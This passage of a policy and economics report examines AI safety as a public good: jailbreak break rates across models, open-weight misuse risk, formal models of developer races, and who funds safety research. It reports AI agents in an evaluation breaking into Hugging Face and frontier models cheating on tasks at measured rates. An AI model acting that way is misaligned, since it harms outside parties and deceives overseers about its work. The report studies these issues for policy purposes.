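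Adequate defences are also fairly new. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on the subject for a decade. He was pessimistic about creating effective defences until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of steady investment. A few years ago, research was probably the more urgent need, and it could be again if attackers found a technique that defeated every current defence.

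Later tests using different measures also found large gaps. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran the same month, participants broke the most resistant model about once in 330 attempts and the least resistant about once in nine.

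The lagging developers can improve. Grok 4.7, a later model than the one FAR.AI broke for $58, ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. This is weak evidence that xAI has caught up, because F5 sells security products and uses its own scoring, but it is a reason not to treat July's ranking as permanent.

In July 2026 WIRED reported that California and New York had passed laws requiring leading developers to publish safety reports, and that Illinois would soon require outside auditors to evaluate their practices. The federal government had no specific requirements. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety also began with local or national rules, which later contributed to international standards. A requirement to publish reports does not make developers adopt any safety practices, though audits could at least reveal which developers are behind.

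### Why good methods may not spread

Safeguards can make a product less useful. A model that refused every request would give attackers no help, but nobody would buy it. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

The biosecurity group SecureBio measures the same trade-off with 542 questions about biology. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. Some of these questions are close to dangerous subjects, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals than these figures suggest, but a biologist working near those subjects would have had a reason to try a competitor.

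In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot made a sacrifice for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model was still not harmless. It solved 12 of the 100 hacking tasks in BB Arena's benchmark *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, while the leading model solved 22. According to FAR.AI, another leading developer had delayed a launch until it could put stronger biological and cyber safeguards in place. It is less clear whether companies would make much larger sacrifices.

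A shared research fund might do more good by making safeguards cheaper than by making them stronger. In the example with three developers, suppose a new method is no more effective than the old ones but so cheap that the laggard doubles its adoption to 0.6. Safety rises from 0.15 to 0.30, more than if K had risen to 0.9 instead. A stronger method could even reduce safety if developers dropped older safeguards for it and then found it too expensive to use properly. With K at 0.9, safety would be lower than at the start if the laggard's adoption fell below one sixth.

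Secrecy explains less of the gaps in FAR.AI's comparison than one might expect, since methods that would close them have already been described publicly. But a description leaves out much of what engineers learn from a year of making a safeguard work, and developers have commercial reasons to keep that knowledge private. Blomquist and colleagues add that countries may keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make everyone safer. Full disclosure can also be dangerous, because the details of a safeguard can help people get round it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or releasing the main principles of a method while protecting sensitive details.

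A method may also fail to carry over from one system to another, even within the same company. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version of the model with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse. This version rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all safeguards in place had refused throughout, so the outer filters would have compensated for the fault.

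If OpenAI can lose a safeguard between two of its own models, a rival can't assume that a published method will work on a model with different training. Some methods are useless to some developers. Filters that run on a company's servers don't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it elsewhere. In the two-stage model, a laggard that could use only half of K would get half the protection for the same effort. Research that made existing methods portable could then double the laggard's protection without discovering any new ones.

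Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better understanding how a model works internally might help people oversee it, but also help them build more sophisticated and riskier applications. Their report lists some work that developers can clearly separate from advances in capability, such as tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research and reliability improvements are harder to separate.

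Even the report blurs the boundary between separable and entangled work. It lists evaluation frameworks as separable, but also lists those that need sophisticated AI reasoning as entangled. It uses interpretability as its example of the paradox, but in its conclusions describes it as something that might be "credibly separated" from capability. A government that wanted to share only the separable work would have to judge individual results, because work in the same field can fall into either category.

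This overlap discourages sharing, because a government has reason to withhold a result that would strengthen a rival. But it also encourages adoption, because a company will quickly adopt a result that improves its product. A fund that paid only for research with no effect on capability would have fewer secrets to protect, but might find it harder to get developers to use the results. It would also have to watch for what Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing", in which people present capability advances as safety work.

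### Misuse: the least guarded capable model

People who want help with an attack can choose which model to ask. FAR.AI expects that someone refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, attract attention or find a model they can break. Better safeguards on the models they have abandoned make no difference.

A badly guarded model is dangerous only if its answers are good enough to use. In Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, "uplift" means how far a response moves somebody towards an outcome that they could not otherwise have reached, or not as quickly or reliably. Confident nonsense provides none. Suppose an attacker can choose among three models:

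| Model | Help it could give, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Share its safeguards block | Help the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| B | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| C | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The attacker would choose B, although C has no safeguards. Making A's safeguards perfect would change nothing. Improving B's would reduce the danger until they blocked 87.5 per cent, after which the attacker would do better with C. If C is no more helpful than a search engine, it provides no uplift, so its lack of safeguards doesn't matter.

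Open-weight models often resemble B or C. Users can run them without the developer's filters, and Artificial Analysis tests them that way to reflect what a motivated attacker could do. The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends heavily on the knowledge it contains. Moonshot removed knowledge during training, a safeguard that stays with the model wherever people run it, although someone with enough skill could try to train the missing material back in.

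For the August 2025 paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high biological risk. Releasing a model openly adds less danger when even its most dangerous version helps people do little that they could not already do by other means.

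That reassurance may not last as open models improve. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in summer 2026, came third on a general index of AI ability, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. In *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute says that in 2024 it first tested a model that outscored biology PhD holders, and that leading models have since gone far beyond them. The institute adds that knowledge alone is far from sufficient. Still, each developer that catches up adds another model whose safeguards could be the weakest link.

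It is less clear whether open-weight models have worse safeguards in general. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they did worst on a new set of safety tests. But *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* rates them generally on a par with proprietary models, and notably worse only on biological risks. The average matters less for this kind of danger, because an attacker needs only one capable model with poor safeguards.

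### Loss of control: the most capable systems

AI systems might also cause harm by acting against the intentions of the people who run them, in ways those people can't correct. For this risk, the developers with the most capable systems matter most. A careless company adds little to the risk for now if its models aren't capable of escaping supervision. The weakest-link rule therefore applies among a small group of leading developers, which others join as their models improve.

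In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in showed how one developer's systems can harm an outsider. Greater care by other AI developers would not have prevented it, because the agents were OpenAI's.

That same month, FAR.AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models best protected against misuse. A developer can therefore lead on one danger and fall short on another, and a single adoption figure for each company would hide this. FAR.AI's tests would not have revealed the problem, because they examined how models respond to harmful requests, while the agents at Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation. An inspector who saw only released products would miss such risks. The incident was far from a catastrophe, so it is better evidence that harm can cross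 company boundaries than of how large the harm could become.

Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle here than lack of adoption. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found cheating by all five frontier models it evaluated. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Among four models whose results it published in November 2026, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google DeepMind's other model in the group, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8 per cent of runs, so the rate can differ a lot between models from the same company.

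This spread suggests that some developers have methods, or at least habits, worth copying. But none of the four models had a rate of zero, and honest behaviour on ordinary tasks would not prove that a more capable system was safe. Even if every developer matched the best one, there would still be no reliable method for preventing loss of control. A large investment in research may therefore do more good for this problem than for the kinds of misuse that FAR.AI studied.

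Such research has to keep up with the most capable systems, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. The leading developer therefore can't wait for followers to solve the problem on less capable models. But followers have some time to adopt what the leader learns before their own models become equally dangerous. If a follower is eight months behind and needs six months to put a method into use, the leader has to share it within two months of reaching the dangerous level. If the leader kept the method secret for a year, the follower would be unprotected for ten months.

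### Defensive tools: the best one available

Tools that protect people from AI-enabled attacks come closest to the best-shot rule, because software makers everywhere can use the best program for finding security flaws before criminals do. But different programs may find different flaws. On BB Arena, the leading model solved 22 of the 100 hacking tasks and two others solved 21 each. If all three solved largely the same tasks, a software maker would need only the best one. If they solved entirely different tasks, they would cover 64 together, and their contributions would add up. Funders would need to know how much the tools overlap before deciding whether to support one or several.

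Attackers may have access to the same models, so a better tool helps defenders only if they get it sooner or use it more thoroughly. Somebody also has to fix the flaws it finds. A company that doesn't fix its own website mainly endangers itself and its customers, but neglected software inside thousands of other products is a weak link for all of them. When that software is open source, outsiders can write the fix themselves, which they can't do for a reluctant AI developer's safety practices.

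## Whether free safety knowledge lowers risk when developers compete

In the two-stage model, the danger was given, and the question was how much of it shared knowledge would remove. But developers partly determine the danger themselves, by choosing how fast to build more capable systems. Just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster, a developer with a safer training method may use it to justify shorter testing or an earlier launch. If developers sped up enough to cancel the whole safety benefit, a fund that gave safety knowledge away would leave the world no safer. Several formal models of AI competition address this objection, but their results differ, partly because they combine the developers' separate choices into a shared risk in different ways.

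### Only the winner's safety counts

Much of this literature builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level counts, whether it is the highest or the lowest, so the aggregation rule is neither best-shot nor weakest-link.

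If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When it is 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, these effects balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, it rises to 67 and 83 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

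The model does not include shared safety research, but a small extension shows that the effect of free knowledge depends on its form. Suppose a free method halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. This is equivalent to doubling μ, so the two teams in the example choose full safety and the risk of disaster drops from 50 per cent to zero.

Now suppose the free method costs no speed and removes a share K of whatever danger a team leaves. The chance of a disaster becomes (1 − K)(1 − s). Skipping a precaution now adds less danger than before, so the teams skip more of them:

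| Share of the danger removed by the free method | Safety each team chooses | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |

A safety method reduces the danger of this race only if it removes more than half of it, and a weak method makes the race more dangerous than having none. On this reasoning, a fund should prefer research that makes precautions less burdensome to research that adds modest baseline protection.

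The example is extreme because the teams' only reason for care is to avoid a disaster if they win. Developers have other reasons to prevent everyday faults such as toxic answers or bad advice. Tsoy modelled a supply chain and found that competition generally leads firms that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. Accidents are costly, and a firm with fewer of them can take business from its rivals. But he excluded catastrophes, which are the main concern here.

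Teams also have less reason to trade safety for speed if the winner shares the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added prize sharing to the Armstrong model. Suppose capabilities are public, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If all the firms had promised half of any prize to good causes, and valued each dollar given as much as 80 cents of their own profit, the leader would choose 0.45.

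### Money saved on safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, which helps them win. In the main version, every developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, so the risks accumulate as in the example with five developers and a careless one. In another version, only the winner can cause one.

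Cheaper compute has the same effect under both rules when the developers are identical. Suppose performance and the effect of safety work each grow with the square root of the compute used for them. If every developer uses four times as much compute and divides it as before, both double. But a more capable system may also be harder to make safe. Cheaper compute leaves the risk unchanged if doubling performance makes safety exactly twice as hard to achieve, and increases the risk if it makes safety more than twice as hard.

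Free safety research would make each unit of safety spending more effective. Jensen and colleagues don't report this case, but their equations give an approximate answer when disasters are already unlikely. If safety spending became eight times as effective, developers would cut it by about three-quarters. Each developer's risk would then fall to about a quarter of its old level, when it could have fallen to an eighth. The developers would mostly keep the money they saved, because spending it on performance would gain them little against rivals doing the same.

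Jensen and colleagues also asked which developer a government should help if it could subsidise compute. A big enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A small subsidy can increase the risk by making the race closer. When better performance makes safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the less productive one, although in one of their examples the safest policy was to help neither.

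Supporting the developer that takes safety most seriously lowers risk if only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree greatly about how hard safety is. It may fail when every developer can cause a disaster, because the less cautious rival cuts corners to keep up. These findings come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they are less certain than a proof. They concern giving compute to one developer, but they also give any fund that plans to support a favoured company, instead of publishing its own results, a reason for caution.

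If a fund pays for research that developers would otherwise have done themselves, it in effect gives them extra resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how extra resources affect firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. A catastrophe caused by one firm harms them all. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, they may use part of the extra money to make AGI safer. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and extra resources make it more dangerous. Taking over the cost of safety research could therefore backfire in a crowded industry, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied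 general resources, not gifts of safety knowledge.

### How much of the benefit goes into speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Three developers compete, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. Each developer has a hazard level, which is the hazard that would exist if the whole industry moved at that developer's speed. The total hazard is the average of these three levels, so each developer contributes a third of it when all go at the same speed. This is a kind of summation in which danger adds up instead of effort.

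Safety knowledge S multiplies a developer's hazard by e^(−S). S grows as in the single-developer model described earlier, with diminishing returns to compute. In the main scenario, each developer gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and there is a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the way. A year of safety research reduces the later hazard to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Developers that go more slowly have more time to learn before each new level of capability.

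The developers still hurry, because each wants the commercial prize. A racing developer accepts another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the total over the whole period) by at least 0.083. If the three decided together, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a developer can win it from a rival by hurrying, but hurrying doesn't make it larger for the industry as a whole. The rest arises because each developer counts only its own third of the hazard.

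Gan then requires every developer to give 25 per cent of its compute to safety. Learning speeds up by 62 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. But the developers also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, the most the requirement allows. If they had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would be about 46 per cent under the same equations, so the extra capability research cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. If the developers gave the same share of compute to safety and jointly chose a limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

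Another of Gan's calculations is closer to a gift of safety knowledge. It makes each month of safety research more productive for every developer, without changing how much compute they spend on it:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if capability research stays at 50% of compute | Share of compute that racing developers choose | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
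| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

In these cases, developers do speed up, as the objection predicts, but the extra speed cancels only 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit. The model may exaggerate this loss because it leaves out revenue from customers. In the last row, developers have no compute left for customers, yet they lose nothing in the model. Real developers need that revenue and couldn't speed up so much.

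The common rule looks far better in the table, but it requires a very long delay. Without extra safety research, it cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute and extends the 18 months to 69. If governments would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47 per cent risk. Doubling the productivity of safety research would do slightly better, even with the developers racing. But that would be hard for a research fund to achieve, since a developer would need nine times as much safety compute to learn twice as fast by using more compute alone.

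All these figures depend on the scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He then set the strength of competition so that racing developers would choose 50 per cent. The model therefore assumes this pace and cannot be evidence for it. If competition were half as strong, they would choose 8 per cent and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as strong, they would choose 95 per cent and the risk would be 81 per cent.

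The gap between racing and coordination is narrower when the original risk is lower. If the original risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. Removing the prize for speed, while each developer still counts only its own share of the hazard, closes 69 per cent of the gap instead of 91. If the original risk is below about 12 per cent, or the transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes developers settle on 50 per cent. Doubling the transition to 36 months has little effect on the main comparison. All the figures for extra safety research assume an original risk of 75 per cent, so the share of the benefit lost to speed could be different if the original risk were lower.

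### Restraint by one developer and publication by all

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06 per cent limit, the others reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. About 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the careful developer's own restraint and the other 4 from its rivals' response.

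Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about setting an example. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, they find that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and by speeding up if it is small.

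Publishing everything would slow the race much more. If all three developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would hurry to win the prize. Each discovery would also move all three to a more dangerous level of capability, so its discoverer would have to take into account the risk from the whole industry. Without these two reasons to go too fast, the developers would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

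Publishing safety findings alone does not have this effect, because a developer can still get ahead in capability. The audits that six AI and chip companies accepted in September 2026 do not have it either, since each company remains free to choose its speed.

Real releases of AI models and research fall well short of full publication. A developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that publishes only part of its work can use the rest to race. Gan's model also omits foreign rivals, who can use what a developer publishes. Because the only catastrophe it considers is a loss of control, it omits people who would use published capabilities for an attack. Full publication could make misuse easier for them by creating badly guarded models. The result is therefore stronger evidence about why developers race than it is for releasing everything.

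### Keeping pace with safety research

Extra safety research has a different effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms can develop AI past a moving safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, the hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm has gone. This makes restraint a weakest-link good, since a firm that holds back doesn't lower the hazard if the other presses on.

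The threshold advances at a fixed rate g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms can race, or they can pace, meaning that they advance no faster than the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Firms that start level with each other and with the threshold cannot sustain pacing if

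λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

and constant racing stops being an equilibrium if

λ > (1 − g)α

Between these values, either can happen.

Take α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.6. If safety advances at 30 per cent of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.7 and 1.4, so the firms can't sustain pacing. At 50 per cent, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the firms may race or pace depending on what they expect of each other. At 80 per cent, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms give up less growth by pacing when the threshold moves quickly.

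Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress favours pacing in this way under a range of assumptions about the hazard. But it doesn't always end racing. If the hazard rises steadily from zero, firms may still race when safety advances almost as fast as they do, because being slightly above the threshold is not very dangerous.

Nobody in the model pays for safety research or can change its speed, so we can only infer what a shared fund would do. If the fund permanently raised g, firms that were already pacing would use the whole benefit to go faster, as the objection predicts, but without any added risk. Firms that were already racing would be at top speed. Because they couldn't accelerate, they would exceed the threshold by less and face less danger, so the loss that Gan calculates cannot occur in this model.

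A single breakthrough would achieve less than a lasting increase in the pace of research. Suppose a breakthrough raised the threshold by one unit while g stayed at 0.5. Firms at the old threshold could race safely for two units of time before they reached the new one and faced the same choice again. Even if each safety discovery is a best-shot good, the world may need a steady supply of them.

The firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can develop a more capable model in secret, it can build a lead before the other responds, and Fudenberg and Koh show that longer delays make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to one another, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. When firms can respond later,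 being watched gives them a reason not to start racing. Developers do respond to one another over months and years, so a model that allows for this is more relevant to the design of an agreement.

The effect of greater danger also differs between models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard ends constant racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger need not deter anyone. If a catastrophe would ruin both firms whichever of them caused it, the expected loss lowers the payoffs from deploying a system and from waiting by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. The results differ because the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make a catastrophe less likely by pausing, while a firm in Tan's expects its rival to deploy anyway. Even in Tan's model, progress in safety research narrows the gap between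 when firms deploy and when it would be best for society, but they still deploy too early.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its launch to learn from its rivals' experience, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. If every developer used the same safety method, their systems might become more alike, which would be another reason for a fund to support several approaches.

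### Funding research without limiting speed

Most of these models support funding safety research even if nobody can limit the race. The clearest exceptions are a weak layer of free protection in the extended Armstrong model and extra resources in a crowded market. In Gan's scenario, more productive research always helps, but racing developers still face a 44 per cent risk when that productivity doubles. A fund could therefore do a lot of good and still leave most of the danger in place.

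This conclusion assumes that developers use the safety knowledge they are given. Higher productivity in Gan's model automatically benefits all three developers, and Fudenberg and Koh's threshold protects both firms equally. But in the tests of safeguards against misuse, developers had left known defences unused. If one of three developers ignored a free method while the other two used it and sped up, the result could be much worse than those in the table.

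The models also leave out the possibility that a developer cuts its own safety research when a fund begins to pay for it. Gan treats each developer's spending on safety as fixed, and Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as fixed. The evidence from medical research suggests that some of this crowding out is likely. The fund would then add less knowledge than it paid for, even before any developer responded to the added safety by moving faster.

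Slowing AI development could also slow safety research, because more capable systems give researchers better subjects to study and may do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this argument for racing in *Against racing to AGI*, though they oppose racing. If the argument is right, a common rule would gain less from each month of delay than Gan calculates, and funding safety research would look better by comparison. But some of that research would become possible only after more dangerous systems existed.

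There is very little evidence on how real developers respond to free safety knowledge. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race. The experiment was designed to compare the influence of the level of risk, people's own attitudes to risk, and their position in the race. The main result, as given in the title, is that falling behind drove unsafe development. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which some groups get a free safety method, and measure how much faster those groups go. Outside the laboratory, they could check whether developers shortened their testing after a new safeguard became public. If position in the race matters as much to companies as it did to the participants, developers that have fallen behind would be the most important to watch.

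## Who should pay, and for what

Scott Barrett, the economist whose categories Grace applied to AI, argues in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that the number of countries that have to pay for a global public good depends largely on its aggregation rule. One or a few states can supply a best-shot good, which he calls a "single best effort". A summation good, or "aggregate effort", needs broad participation. A weakest-link good needs every country, so those that care most have to help countries that can't do their share and put pressure on any that refuse.

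Asteroid defence is a best-shot good, because one country with suitable missiles could protect everybody. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that a capable state may gain enough from such a good to pay for it alone. Economists call a party in that position a privileged provider. The good may still go undersupplied, since each capable state would rather another paid. Suppose a defence system costs 10 and is worth 30 to one country and 15 to each of two others. Any of the three would gain by paying the full cost, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. If the system costs 40, no country will build it alone, but the three would gain 20 by building it together and would still not need money from anyone else.

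Eradicating polio requires success in every country, because the virus can spread again from the last place where it survives. A vaccination campaign in a country whose government has collapsed may therefore decide the outcome for everyone. For this reason, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself be a collective good, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to support failing ones.

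Money is less useful when a country can afford to act but doesn't want to. Barrett compares two treaties that depended on aggregate effort. The Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases, applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly finds the comparison plausible but incomplete, because good, cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals already existed, whereas replacing fossil fuels cost far more. Sanctions may have worked partly because compliance was cheap. This is another reason to fund research that makes AI safeguards cheaper before trying to impose them on reluctant developers.

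Some goods need hardly any money. One example in *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 Carnegie Council talk by Barrett, is the coordination of international time. Once most countries use the same system of time zones, each of the rest gains by using it too. A common format for reporting safety test results would be similar.

Anomaly also thinks Barrett stretches the public goods framework too far by applying it to human rights and cloning, where people disagree about what they want. In Anomaly's view, the framework is attractive because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial, whatever their morals. A fund backed by many governments would do well to observe the same limit. Nearly every government wants to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, but they would not all pay to give AI models the same political values.

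### Who pays for safety research in 2026

The largest outside funder with published figures is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

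Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Tying some of the money to recruitment is sensible while experienced researchers are scarce. Resolution plans to pursue several connected lines of research, much like the single organisation with three approaches that did best in the earlier example. It will also pass on a small part of the base to outside researchers and to infrastructure that the whole field uses.

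The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, is organised very differently. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and later contributions raised this to £27 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including Canadian and Australian public bodies, four technology companies and several philanthropies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get access to computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

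Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, announced a third arrangement in October 2026. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) describes a plan to give British research on the safety and security of AI agents $50 million of computing a year for five years. Most of it will go to the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and for two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the support is computing capacity, not grants, and Nvidia had not yet decided which cloud companies would supply it or on what terms.

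| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Where the research happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving, alone at first | Up to $160 million | Mainly one organisation |
| The Alignment Project | 16 public bodies, companies and philanthropies | £27 million | 60 separate projects |
| Nvidia's UK programme | Nvidia | $250 million of computing over five years | Several British institutions |

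The Alignment Project has the most funders but the least money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million, which implies that the project's full £27 million is worth about $36 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times that total. Nvidia's computing is harder to compare because researchers can't pay salaries with it, and it may cost Nvidia less than $250 million to supply.

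The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them. Funding the other 41 at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of those proposals, but a shortage of ideas does not seem to have limited the programme's size.

The institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. Applications are now closed, and it says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This is consistent with governments leaving alignment research to Coefficient Giving, but also with a change in the institute's budget or priorities.

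### Is there a privileged provider?

Many governments would gain by funding a large alignment programme on their own, if the programme made even a slight difference. If a catastrophe would cost a country $10 trillion, paying Resolution's whole $160 million would be worthwhile if the research lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 60,000. A country with a tenth as much at stake would need a reduction of one in 6,000. Nobody knows whether any particular grant achieves this, but a government could afford these sums without partners.

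There are therefore many possible privileged providers. The difficulty is that leaders would rather have another capable country pay, as Anomaly describes for single best efforts. A philanthropic funder largely avoids this problem. In the running example, a philanthropist who counted everyone's gains would aim for the joint optimum of 3.91 units of effort, and would stop early only if they ran out of money or of projects they believed in.

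Coefficient Giving cites a different limit, staff time. If it already finds more good projects than its grantmakers can examine, giving it extra money would achieve less than setting up a second funder with its own staff. A government could therefore contribute judgement as well as money, provided it doesn't simply copy Coefficient Giving's choices.

Several apparently separate organisations depend on those choices. Besides Resolution, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also names Coefficient Giving as one of the principal supporters, alongside Schmidt Sciences and others. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides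 the grantmaker who investigated it.

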